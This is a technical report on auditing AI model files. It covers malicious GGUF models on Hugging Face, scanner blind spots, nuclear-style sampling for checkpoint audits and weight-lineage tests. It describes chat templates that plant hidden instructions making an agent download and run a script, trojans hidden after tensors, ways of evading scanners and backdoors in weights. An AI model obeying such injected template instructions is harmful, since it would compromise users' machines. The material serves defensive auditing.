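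During the July break-in, monitoring software from HiddenLayer, an outside company, happened to catalogue two public Hugging Face repositories in which the agents had left files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* gives a total of 544 objects, of which the software retrieved 510. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* gives 547 and doesn't explain the difference. The retrieved copies let investigators study the agents' files without relying on the two companies' logs. But they come from only two repositories, and the uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign of about 108 hours, so they can't show whether the agents altered a model somewhere else.

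Outside copies are most useful for checking popular models. If an intruder altered a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, any one of them could discover the change by comparing copies. A little-used model may have no outside copy except its developer's, and a private model usually has none that strangers could compare. Altering such a model would put fewer people at risk, but an intruder who wanted to harm one particular company might choose it for that reason.

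A host could extend this protection to every model by publishing one hash each day. The host would list each model's current commit IDs, combine the lists in a hash tree and publish the 32-byte root for anyone to save. After a break-in, the host would produce a model's old list and at most 22 other hashes, enough for a tree of three million models. If these hashed to the saved root, the user would know which commits the model had on that day, even if nobody outside the host had downloaded it.

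## Scanning every public model on one host

Matching hashes show that a file has not changed since upload, but they don't help if the uploader put something harmful in it from the start. An auditor has to look inside files to find such content, and in November 2026 a researcher did this for every public model on Hugging Face.

A scan on 26 November covered 3,273,389 public model repositories. Düzgün published the results in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), through a security project named Malspark. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Five of these repositories were malicious.

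They belonged to two accounts. Mir2k had published two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer and steals saved passwords. The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small model whose chat template is written to make an AI agent download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it does is unknown.

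The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The report's title describes these as more than 2,400 victims, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the report itself says downloads are not people. The number of infected computers is unknown. Loading one of the Mir2k files does not start the hidden program, because the user first has to run a command.

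### How a scan covers petabytes

At the hashing speed that Dhekne measured, one computer would need about three months to read 2.56 petabytes. A static scan can skip nearly all of it, because a GGUF file has a fixed order:

1. A header and a table of metadata, including the settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template.
2. A table of tensors, which gives the position of each one.
3. Padding, so that the weights start at a round position.
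4. The weights.

Düzgün's scan used HTTP range requests, which ask a server for specific bytes of a file, to fetch the beginning and end of each GGUF file but not the weights in between. It also analysed 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them.

If a scanner needs 10 MB from each of 500,000 files, the total is 5 terabytes, or about 0.2% of 2.56 petabytes. At Dhekne's speed, that takes less than five hours. Hugging Face already used this method in its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024), fetching only the header bytes of GGUF files to look for templates that exploited a vulnerability.

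The scan was less thorough than its total of 3.27 million repositories suggests. Its search for hidden data at the end of a file applies only to GGUF files, which about 7% of the repositories contain. Safetensors files do not need this search because their loader rejects files with extra data. Pickle files need a scan that examines their instructions instead.

### Data after the last tensor

A scanner uses the tensor table to calculate where the model's data should end. It adds the starting position of the weights to the end position of the last tensor and compares the sum with the length of the file.

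For example, if the weights start at byte 8,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should have 5,008,000,000 bytes. If the server reports 5,020,000,000, the table does not account for 12 million bytes. Padding can explain a few leftover bytes but not 12 MB.

Tools for running models on a personal computer, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read only the positions listed in the table, so a model with a program attached works normally and triggers no warning.

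*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the size of the hidden program as 11.47 MB. In one file, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would see only filler. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners flagged neither file in Düzgün's tests.

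Comparing lengths exposes both files because the scanner can detect that something is there without recognising the program. The comparison also works on files of any size, whereas Hugging Face's own virus scan, according to Cornelißen, covers only files under 2 GB. Many language models are larger.

Extra data is not always malicious. A faulty conversion tool could leave some behind, so an auditor still has to examine what the scan finds.

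Düzgün also released gguf-radar, an open-source tool that checks a GGUF file for hidden data and suspicious templates, on disk or over the network. It can also write a copy with the same weights but without the hidden data. The copy has a different hash, so it won't match the publisher's manifest or signature. A user who has the original developer's release is better off using that.

Cornelißen did not test gguf-radar and advises people to read its code first, since the project had been public for only two days at that point. The claims about what it detects come from its author.

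### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A chat template can add text that never appears in the chat window. If the user's message contains a common phrase, the template in the timdedid models inserts a false system instruction for an agent to download and run the script. In the Mir2k models, the altered template adds an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user runs this command, it extracts the hidden program from the model file and starts it.

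Many programs run chat templates in a restricted environment that blocks access to the operating system. These attacks work within this environment, using ordinary template functions to add ordinary text. The harm comes from what the model or the user does next, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous code will miss these attacks.

Pillar Security (2025), which demonstrated this kind of attack in July 2025, recommends checking templates for unexpected conditions and hidden instructions. But normal templates also contain conditions, and many add a default system message. A scanner can list these features, but someone has to decide which are harmful.

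At this scale, even a good rule produces many false alarms. If a rule wrongly flags one harmless template in 1,000, it will flag about 570 of the 572,184 templates in Düzgün's scan, far more than are malicious. Düzgün reviewed the suspicious repositories by hand and excluded security tests and research samples, which left the five.

Comparing a template with the original developer's version is more reliable, and Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* recommends it. Any difference then needs an explanation, even if the text looks harmless. But some differences have good reasons, such as adding tool support missing from the original.

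Hashing the templates can reduce the work. Pillar Security reports that about 2,600 of the more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face had distinct chat templates in January 2026. If most of the others use copies of a few common templates, an auditor can review each template once and apply the result to its other copies.

Users can also supply a template they have checked, which overrides the one inside the file. llama.cpp and Ollama, another program for running models locally, both allow this. The hidden program would remain in the Mir2k files, but the model would no longer print the command that starts it.

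### Templates changed after publication

According to Düzgün's report, the hidden program was already in both files when Mir2k uploaded them, and only the templates were still harmless. 黃's article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, instead describes the early files as completely clean. Anyone who kept an early download can check for the hidden program by comparing the file's length with its tensor table.

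Cornelißen and Faisal date the uploads to 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) mentions only 22 November, as the day the account created its repositories, so all three sources can be right. Mir2k rewrote the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart.

The result of a scan would therefore have depended on its date:

| Date of scan | Hidden program | Chat templates |
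|---|---|---|
| 21 November | The account did not exist yet | The account did not exist yet |
| 23 November | In one file | Harmless |
| 25 November | In both files | Harmless |
| 27 November | In both files | Altered |

A scan of templates alone would have passed both models on 25 November, but the templates changed the next day. Düzgün's scan ran that same day. If it had reached the two repositories some hours earlier, it might have found only the hidden programs.

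A scan result should therefore identify both the repository and the commit it applies to. To keep its results current, a host needs to rescan a repository only when the commit ID changes.

Pinning an old version would have given only partial protection. A user who had pinned the 22 November commit would have kept the harmless template but also the hidden program.

Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. A scan would find nothing in an empty repository, but the account could have filled one on the day the real model came out, when many people would have been searching for it.

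Other attackers were active within days of the scan. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign mostly on 29 and 30 November. The attackers set up at least 3,501 Spaces on Hugging Face and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty, to lead visitors to malware on other sites. Düzgün's scan would have missed any repositories created after it ran, and it did not cover Spaces, where most of the campaign's Hugging Face pages were.

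Hugging Face had disabled all five Malspark repositories by 28 November, according to Faisal. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library the next day. Cornelißen found it without downloading the model, by matching the SHA-256 hash in the manifest on Ollama's site to the one in Düzgün's report. Other hosts can use the hash of a known malicious file to find exact copies quickly, but not copies in which the uploader has changed even one character of the template.

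### What other surveys counted

*Canary*, a project that scanned about 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates. It looked for templates that change a model's behaviour without running any code. The security company Protect AI, working with Hugging Face, had earlier scanned models for a wider range of problems and found approximately 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026).

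| Survey | What it covered | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files | Data after the last tensor, harmful templates | 5 malicious repositories |
| *Canary* | About 185,000 GGUF models | Templates that change behaviour without running code | 24 malicious templates |
| Protect AI | More than 4 million "models" | Unsafe or suspicious content | About 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |

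Protect AI flagged more than 1% of the models it scanned, while Düzgün found fewer than two malicious repositories per million. These figures cannot be compared as infection rates, and most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Protect AI flagged models for suspicious issues, which may turn out to be harmless. The average flagged model had about seven such issues.

Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, but Protect AI had scanned more than four million models by May. Protect AI must have counted something other than current public repositories, perhaps different versions of the same model.

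The difference between 24 templates and five repositories is harder to explain. One template can occur in many repositories, and three of Düzgün's five held the same file. Some of the templates in *Canary* may have come from security researchers, whose test uploads Düzgün excluded. Hugging Face or the owners may have removed some between the two scans, and Düzgün's scan may have missed some.

*Canary* claims zero false positives, meaning that none of the 24 flagged templates was harmless. This is the project's own figure, and it depends on who judged the templates and what they counted as malicious. It also doesn't measure how many harmful templates the scan missed, and a scanner that flags only the most blatant cases can avoid false positives while missing most attacks.

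Measuring how much a scanner misses requires running it on files known to be harmful. Pillar Security, for example, tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running them, and reports that its files passed all the automated checks then in use. Running both scanners on the same set of such files would reveal more about them than the totals in the table do.

*Trust at Inference Time* is another survey of GGUF templates, by Splunk, a company that makes monitoring software. Hundreds of thousands of GGUF files were publicly available, and Splunk wanted to know whether any of their templates looked suspicious. It first worked out what a poisoned template would do, then looked for signs of that in the files. This method can find new templates that a search for known attacks could miss, but only if they serve a purpose that Splunk thought of.

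### Files that scanners misread

Picklescan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, compares the functions in a pickle file with a list of dangerous ones. According to the security company ReversingLabs, researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but were not on the list. A scanner that uses a list of permitted functions instead avoids this problem but flags more harmless files.

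ReversingLabs found malicious models whose pickle files were broken, and Picklescan could not scan them properly. A broken file can still do harm because Python follows its instructions in order and may carry out the harmful ones before it reaches the fault.

Hugging Face's scan results showed no warning for two of these models. Two other scanners had found no problem, and Picklescan apparently had not recognised the file as a pickle. If a scanner can't read a file, it should report that as a separate result. Otherwise a survey can count the file as scanned although nobody has examined its contents.

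GGUF files can cause a similar problem. If the scanner and the program that runs the model use different software to read the file, they may interpret an irregular file differently. The scanner may then find a harmless template while the program uses another one from the same file, as security researchers have demonstrated with llama.cpp. A scanner can guard against this by rejecting every file that departs from the specification, or by reading files with the same software that will load them.

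People who inspect templates by eye face the same risk. Pillar Security found that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar reported its findings to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025, and both left it to users to vet the models they download. An auditor should therefore take the template from the downloaded file, not the web page.

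### What a complete scan leaves untested

A scan can cover every repository on a host and still test only a few properties of each. The table shows how a check of GGUF headers and file ends, like Düzgün's, would handle different problems.

| Problem | Would the scan find it? |
|---|---|
| A program after the last tensor | Yes |
| Harmful instructions in the template | Only if the rule or a reviewer recognises them |
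| Data in oversized padding before the weights | Yes, if it checks the width of the padding |
| Data hidden among the weights | No |
| A malicious script next to the model | No |
| A backdoor in the weights | No |
| Correct files under the wrong name | No |

Düzgün did not find the padding trick or data hidden among the weights in any public model, but reproduced both in the laboratory. The hidden data occupies bytes that do not affect the model's calculations. A scan that skips the weights to save time cannot find this data, but a tool that reads the complete file can look for it.

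A tool that reads every byte may still miss some hidden data. In 2021, researchers used a method named EvilModel to store malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. Like the flipped mantissa bit in the earlier example, these changes are too small to notice without an earlier hash or a clean copy.

Malware can also be in a separate file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI product and used a Python script to install data-stealing software. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. HiddenLayer linked it to six more repositories with a similar script. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, but a scan of only GGUF files would have missed the script in all of them.

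## Sampling and physical inspection: what carries over

Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on Hugging Face, but it read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file. Running every model to test its behaviour would have taken far more resources. Nuclear inspectors work under similar limits. *Statistics applied to safeguards* explains that they usually examine only part of an inventory and infer the condition of the rest from that sample.

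The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. A checkpoint auditor can use the IAEA's sampling rule almost unchanged, but some of the agency's other methods depend on physical properties that files don't have.

### How inspectors check a nuclear inventory

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

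The work at a site starts from the operator's list of items, such as containers of uranium powder. A technical manual by the IAEA (1982) describes these activities:

1. Check the totals in the operator's records, and compare the records with the reports that the agency has already received.
2. Count the items and compare the number with the list.
3. Pick items at random from the list, find them, and recalculate their recorded amounts from the original data.
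4. Give each of these items a quick test. An inspector may tip a container to judge whether it weighs about as much as it should, or use a radiation meter to check that the uranium is of roughly the right kind.
5. Measure some items precisely, by weighing them and analysing a small amount of the material.

Radiation measurements have an uncertainty of about 1–10%, compared with 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors use both because a thief can choose how much to take from each container. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the agency divides the work between quick and precise measurements. Quick, rough measurements of many containers can reveal that a few are nearly empty. Detecting small thefts from many containers requires precise measurements, but a random sample is likely to include some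 of the affected containers.

Seals and cameras reduce the need to remeasure items. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a seal check as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering.

### The sampling rule

Suppose an archive has *N* checkpoints, of which *d* are bad, and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. The probability that the first bad checkpoint stays out of the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, all *n* picks came from the other *N* − 1 checkpoints, so the second bad one stays out with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), which is slightly lower. Multiplying one such factor for each bad checkpoint gives the exact probability of missing them all:

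(1 − *n*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *n*/(*N* − *d* + 1)).

If *d* is small compared with *N*, the factors are nearly equal and the product is close to

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*.

The auditor sets this equal to *b*, the highest acceptable probability of missing everything, and solves for *n*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)), rounded up.

The approximation uses the largest factor every time, so it slightly overstates the risk and gives a sample a little larger than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact calculation saves at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear inspection.

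The IAEA's manual calculates *d* from the amount of material whose loss the inspectors want to detect. A thief who wants to falsify as few records as possible will empty each chosen container completely, so *d* is the missing amount divided by the amount per container. Finding a single bad container in the sample counts as detection. In one example, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. That amount fills 75 containers, and the formula gives a sample of 470. In another, they want the same chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from 360 containers with 0.375 kg each. The thief would have to empty about 21 containers, and the inspectors need to test 48.

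If the quick test in the uranium plant detects only shortfalls above 20%, the thief can take 4 kg from each of 375 containers without failing the test. The inspectors then need precise measurements, but a sample of 96 containers is enough because so many are affected.

The manual also shows that spreading a theft over several parts of a plant does not reduce the thief's risk of detection if the inspectors sample each part by the same formula. The same is true of checkpoints. Suppose an archive keeps 500 checkpoints on each of two servers, and the auditor tests 130 from each. The probability of missing any one bad checkpoint is 0.74. If six of the ten bad ones are on the first server and four on the second, the probability of missing all of them is about 0.74⁶ × 0.74⁴, or 5%, and any other split gives the same result.

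### A sample of 1,000 checkpoints

For an archive of 1,000 checkpoints and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Bad checkpoints | Checkpoints to test |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

Sampling is therefore efficient for finding widespread faults, such as a script mislabelling a tenth of the archive, but nearly useless for finding one bad file.

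Testing a sample of 259 checkpoints would probably catch at least one bad checkpoint if the archive held ten or more, provided the test recognises bad ones. A single bad checkpoint would escape a sample of this size 74% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't show that the whole archive is clean.

Accepting a higher miss rate lets an auditor inspect far fewer checkpoints. The IAEA's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common target probabilities of detection. With ten bad checkpoints among 1,000, these targets would require samples of 23, 67 and 206. A low target can make sense if the auditor returns often and picks a new sample each time, but only for faults that last until the next visit.

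### When sampling saves money

An auditor who is comparing hashes rarely needs to sample. A thousand files of 140 GB each total 140 TB. Hashing them in a single stream takes five days at the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, about 322 MB per second. A hundred parallel streams take about 72 minutes if the storage can deliver 32 GB per second. Hashing a sample of 259 files on the same equipment would take about 19 minutes, so sampling would save less than an hour and lose the certainty of a full check.

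Behaviour tests take more computing time. If testing one checkpoint takes two hours on a machine with several GPUs, testing all 1,000 on that machine takes 83 days, while testing a sample of 259 takes about 22 days. The auditor can therefore divide the work as the IAEA does, running the quick check on every file and behaviour tests on a random sample.

Tests are scarce in the US programme that monitors ageing nuclear weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported in 1996 that they were behind schedule. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, the Department of Energy had reduced its planned tests of the Air Force's intercontinental missiles from three a year to two. By 2007 the backlog of required tests was growing. GAO's *NNSA Should Evaluate the Role of the Enhanced Surveillance Program* describes a plan from that year to use models to predict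 the effects of ageing without dismantling weapons. Checkpoints are easier to audit in this respect, because testing a copy does not use up the original.

But a behaviour test can also overlook a fault in a checkpoint that it does examine. The IAEA's glossary therefore separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of recognising it as defective. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how inspectors could search satellites for nuclear warheads, combines the two. If a test recognises a bad item with probability κ, the probability of missing all *d* of them is approximately

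(1 − κ*n*/*N*)^*d*.

If ten of 1,000 checkpoints are bad and the test recognises every bad checkpoint it is run on, the auditor has to test 259 to keep the chance of missing all ten at 5%. If the test recognises only half of them, the auditor has to test 518. If it recognises only one in five, testing all 1,000 still leaves an 11% chance of missing all ten, so the auditor needs a better test.

### Checking files on somebody else's server

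An owner who stores checkpoints with a cloud provider would normally have to download them to hash them. Asking the provider for the hashes is not enough, because the provider could have saved the hashes and lost the files.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed a check that avoids the download:

1. Before uploading the file, the owner divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each. The owner uploads the blocks and the tags, and keeps the key.
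2. To check the file later, the owner sends a random challenge that selects some of the blocks.
3. The provider combines the selected blocks into one short value and their tags into another, and returns both.
4. The owner uses the key to check that the two values fit together.

The provider can't prepare the answers in advance, because each challenge selects different blocks. It also can't compute a correct answer without the selected blocks, except by guessing them. The tags combine in the same way as the blocks, so the reply stays the same size however many blocks the owner selects.

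*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account of the method by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. A challenge of 460 random blocks detects the corruption with a probability of more than 99%, because the chance of missing every corrupted block is about 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%. The size of the file hardly matters, so 460 blocks are also enough for a file with ten million blocks if 1% are corrupted.

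For a 140 GB model, however, 1% is 1.4 GB. The check will expose a provider that has deleted part of the file to save space, but an altered weight affects only one block. If the blocks are 1 MB each, there are 140,000 of them, and a challenge of 460 blocks has about a 0.3% chance of including the altered one. An owner who repeated the challenge every day would need ten months on average to find it. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks can't detect such small changes.

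Their remedy is to add redundant blocks before the upload, as in the erasure coding described earlier. With eight extra blocks for every 100, the owner can rebuild up to eight lost blocks in each group. An attacker who knew which blocks belonged together could cause permanent loss by destroying nine from the same group. The owner therefore assigns blocks to groups in a secret random order and encrypts the extra blocks. The attacker then has to damage many blocks across the file to have a good chance of ruining one group, and random challenges are likely to detect damage on that scale. In tests with suitable settings, adding redundancy reduced the probability of a successful attack from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

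This protects the owner's ability to recover the original, but it doesn't protect someone who downloads the file and runs it. In the version that Ateniese and colleagues prefer, the original blocks stay readable and in their normal order, and the redundant blocks follow them. A program that loads only the original blocks will therefore load the altered weight. As with any baseline, the owner also has to compute the tags while holding a correct copy.

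### Proving that nobody chose the sample

Sampling works only if the party under inspection can't influence the choice of sample. The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections at some factories. The operator regularly sends the agency its operating data, so by the time inspectors arrive, the operator has already declared what should be there.

A developer who keeps checkpoints private could offer outsiders a sample, but they would have no way to tell whether the developer had picked the good ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a solution. They mainly discuss private test questions for AI models, but the method works for any list of files:

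1. The developer hashes every file, hides each hash by combining it with a secret random value and hashing again, and signs the resulting list.
2. The developer sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A few seconds later, a public network publishes a random number that no single party controls. This number determines the sample.
4. The developer reveals the selected files, and anyone can check that they match the list and the random number.

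If the developer replaces a bad file after learning the selection, the new file won't match the list. The selection stays random as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and too few members of the network collude to control its output.

A developer could still cheat by submitting several versions of the list, for example with the files in a different order, and showing outsiders only the one with the most favourable draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, the probability of escaping detection rises from 35% with one draw to 88% with five. To prevent this, the auditor and the developer agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor also asks the servers directly which list they received, so the developer can't abandon an unfavourable draw and blame a technical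 fault.

Sampling from a developer's list of checkpoints can't show that the list is complete, so a developer can hide a bad checkpoint by leaving it off. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with undeclared material, which no sample of declared containers will include. A published schedule of checkpoints, like Pythia's, provides a partial check, because the developer would have to explain why the list had fewer entries than the schedule.

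### Copies and double counting

Checkpoints often share faults because somebody copied the same bad file, as happened in the Pythia archive. The sampling rule holds whether the ten bad files have separate faults or are copies of one another, because the probability comes from the auditor's random choice.

Whether the bad files are identical affects how well the auditor can recognise them. The formula with κ treats each bad file as a separate opportunity to notice a fault. If a test has a 50% chance of recognising each of ten unrelated faults, the chance of missing all ten is about one in 1,000. If the ten files are identical and the test always gives the same result for the same file, that chance is one in two. Similarly, twenty identical copies that pass a test provide only one piece of evidence. The auditor should group the files by hash, then sample from the distinct ones.

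Random sampling is also a poor way to find the copies. A sample of 259 from 1,000 checkpoints includes both members of a given duplicate pair only 6.7% of the time. Comparing hashes across the entire archive, as with Pythia, works much better.

The IAEA's glossary describes a related trick called borrowing, in which two facilities move the same nuclear material between them so that inspectors count it twice. Inspecting both facilities at the same time prevents this. It doesn't help with checkpoints, because copies of the same checkpoint can be in many places at once, so the auditor has to pool the hashes of different models instead.

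### Seals and custody

Opening a sealed container normally damages the seal, but changing a file leaves no such physical trace, and an intruder with sufficient access can also reset the file's modification date.

A signed manifest can reveal tampering, as a seal does. But an inspector can see that a seal is broken, while a changed file looks normal to its user until somebody checks it against the manifest. An intruder who steals the signing key can also sign the altered file, which will then pass the check.

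Custody records can supply some of the evidence that the file lacks. An archive can limit who may write to its storage and keep the access logs on a separate system. Like the IAEA's cameras, these logs can show who opened the storage and when, but they are useful only if they cover the whole period.

Gaps in custody are less serious for files than for nuclear material. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify the country's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance about them. An archive that is missing six months of access logs can still verify every file against a manifest kept elsewhere during that time. Without such a manifest, the archive may never find out what happened to the files.

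### Measuring a file without a record

An inspector can weigh an unlabelled container and determine how much uranium it holds, but can learn nothing from the hash of an unlabelled checkpoint without a baseline to compare it with.

An inspector can measure some properties of a model without any record, including the number of weights, their range and the loss on a sample of text. The inspector can't tell from these whether it is the right model, since two checkpoints from the same run can have the same shape and almost the same loss.

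Nuclear accounting also has the advantage that material does not disappear. The stock at the start of a period, plus receipts and minus shipments, should equal the stock at the end, apart from measurement errors and small process losses. If someone removes 8 kg, the books no longer balance. But replacing one checkpoint with another leaves the number of files, and usually their total size, unchanged.

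Still, inspectors need records to know how much material should be there, and they compare the operator's on-site records with reports the agency already holds. A developer could create a similar second record by sending each checkpoint's hash to an outside organisation as soon as the training software saves the checkpoint.

### Whose instruments

Inspectors can take their own measurements and check that the operator's instruments work. The simplest test is to tip the container by hand.

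An auditor can see a file only through software, so an intruder who controls the storage system could have it return the original file to a known auditor and the altered one to everyone else. In a milder example of the same problem, Pillar Security found that Hugging Face's website could show a clean template for a file containing a malicious one.

The auditor can reduce this risk by downloading files through an ordinary user account at random times and hashing them on a separate computer with independently obtained software. This resembles a short-notice inspection, since the intruder doesn't know which requests come from the auditor. With direct access to the hardware, the auditor can also connect a disk to another machine and read it there, though the data still passes through the disk's built-in software.

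### How much an attacker has to change

The manual also treats inspection as a contest in which the thief chooses the containers least likely to lead to detection, and the IAEA's inspectors choose the sample sizes that work best against this strategy. These sample sizes are almost the same as those from the simple formula.

But the thief in these calculations needs a certain amount of material. Taking less from each container means taking from more containers, which makes the sample more likely to include one of them. This is why the inspectors can justify assuming 75 bad containers instead of one.

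Someone who tampers with a checkpoint has no such minimum. Fogel and colleagues needed to change only a tiny part of one model to plant their backdoor. An intruder who wants to harm the users of one checkpoint needs to alter only that one, so an auditor who relies on sampling has to assume *d* = 1 and test 950 of the 1,000. The intruder can also choose a change that no routine behaviour test reveals, such as a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Then κ is close to zero, and even testing all 1,000 would not help.

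A full hash check against an earlier baseline avoids both problems. If there is no baseline, the auditor should always test the final checkpoint and choose the others to test at random. An intruder will probably prefer the final checkpoint because most people download that one. Keeping the random choice secret until the tests begin prevents an intruder with access to the archive from restoring the selected files beforehand.

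## Checking where a set of weights came from

If an archive has no earlier hashes or trusted copies, an auditor can still test claims about a checkpoint's lineage (the training runs, fine-tunes, conversions and copies that led to it). The auditor can compare the weights of different models, which requires no records, or repeat parts of the training, which works only if the developer saved the necessary records during training.

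Documentation often doesn't identify the model from which a set of weights was derived. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack this information. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes working it out from the weights instead.

### Testing whether two models are related

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to disprove, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. Only the starting weights are treated as random, so models that began from separate random weights count as independent even if they learned from the same text or one learned by imitating the other's answers. A fine-tune, made by training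 an existing model further, is not independent of its parent.

The test relies on a symmetry inside the network. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block with thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights, and the block adds up the units' results. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their weights, changes neither the sum nor the model's behaviour.

Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and common training methods ignore a unit's position. Training could therefore have produced the same units in any other order with equal probability. This lets an auditor create valid comparison models by shuffling, without training anything:

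1. Measure how similar model A is to model B, for example by the L2 distance between their weights.
2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a different random order.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A is, add one and divide by 100. The result is the *p*-value.

If the models are unrelated, the real order of A's units is no closer to B than a random order, so every *p*-value from 0.01 to 1 is equally likely. If B is a fine-tune of A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and shuffling removes that resemblance. None of the 99 shuffled copies is then as close to B as A itself, so the *p*-value is 0.01.

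This calculation requires no assumptions about how anyone made B or about the training data. Raw distances are hard to interpret because, as the Pythia files showed, the same similarity can be normal for one pair of models and alarming for another. The shuffled copies solve this problem by showing how similar this pair would be by chance.

A smaller *p*-value would require more copies, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in A with a different unit in B to maximize the total cosine similarity of their weights. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. The software computes a *p*-value for each layer from the rank correlation between the paired units' positions in A and B, then combines the *p*-values across layers.

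### Results on Llama models

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The tests identified all 69. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Actual relationship | *p*, 99 shuffled copies | *p*, pairing of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first version) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 |
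| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Related | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Related | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Related | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a hard case because its developers started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' outputs would have been less reliable. Of Code Llama, Amber and the first Llama, only Code Llama is related to Llama 2, yet its outputs differ the most from Llama 2's.

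The pairing test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. Two other models of that size gave *p*-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the data order. They ran four tests at four points in training, and the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. The lowest is unremarkable, since about one in 20 p-values falls below 0.05 by chance.

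The definition of independence limits what the test could show about Pythia. The standard and deduplicated 2.8B models were still nearly identical after 1,000 training steps, which suggests that both started from the same random weights. If so, the test would find them related regardless of the text each was trained on.

### When someone rearranges the weights

Someone can hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. The shuffle doesn't change the model's behavior, but unit 5 no longer corresponds to unit 5 in the original, so the tests above fail.

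Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a version that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. In many language models, each hidden unit has two rows of weights, called the gate and the up projection, and multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units without changing the output apparently has to move both rows together. The test runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the gate values and once by the up-projection values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance.

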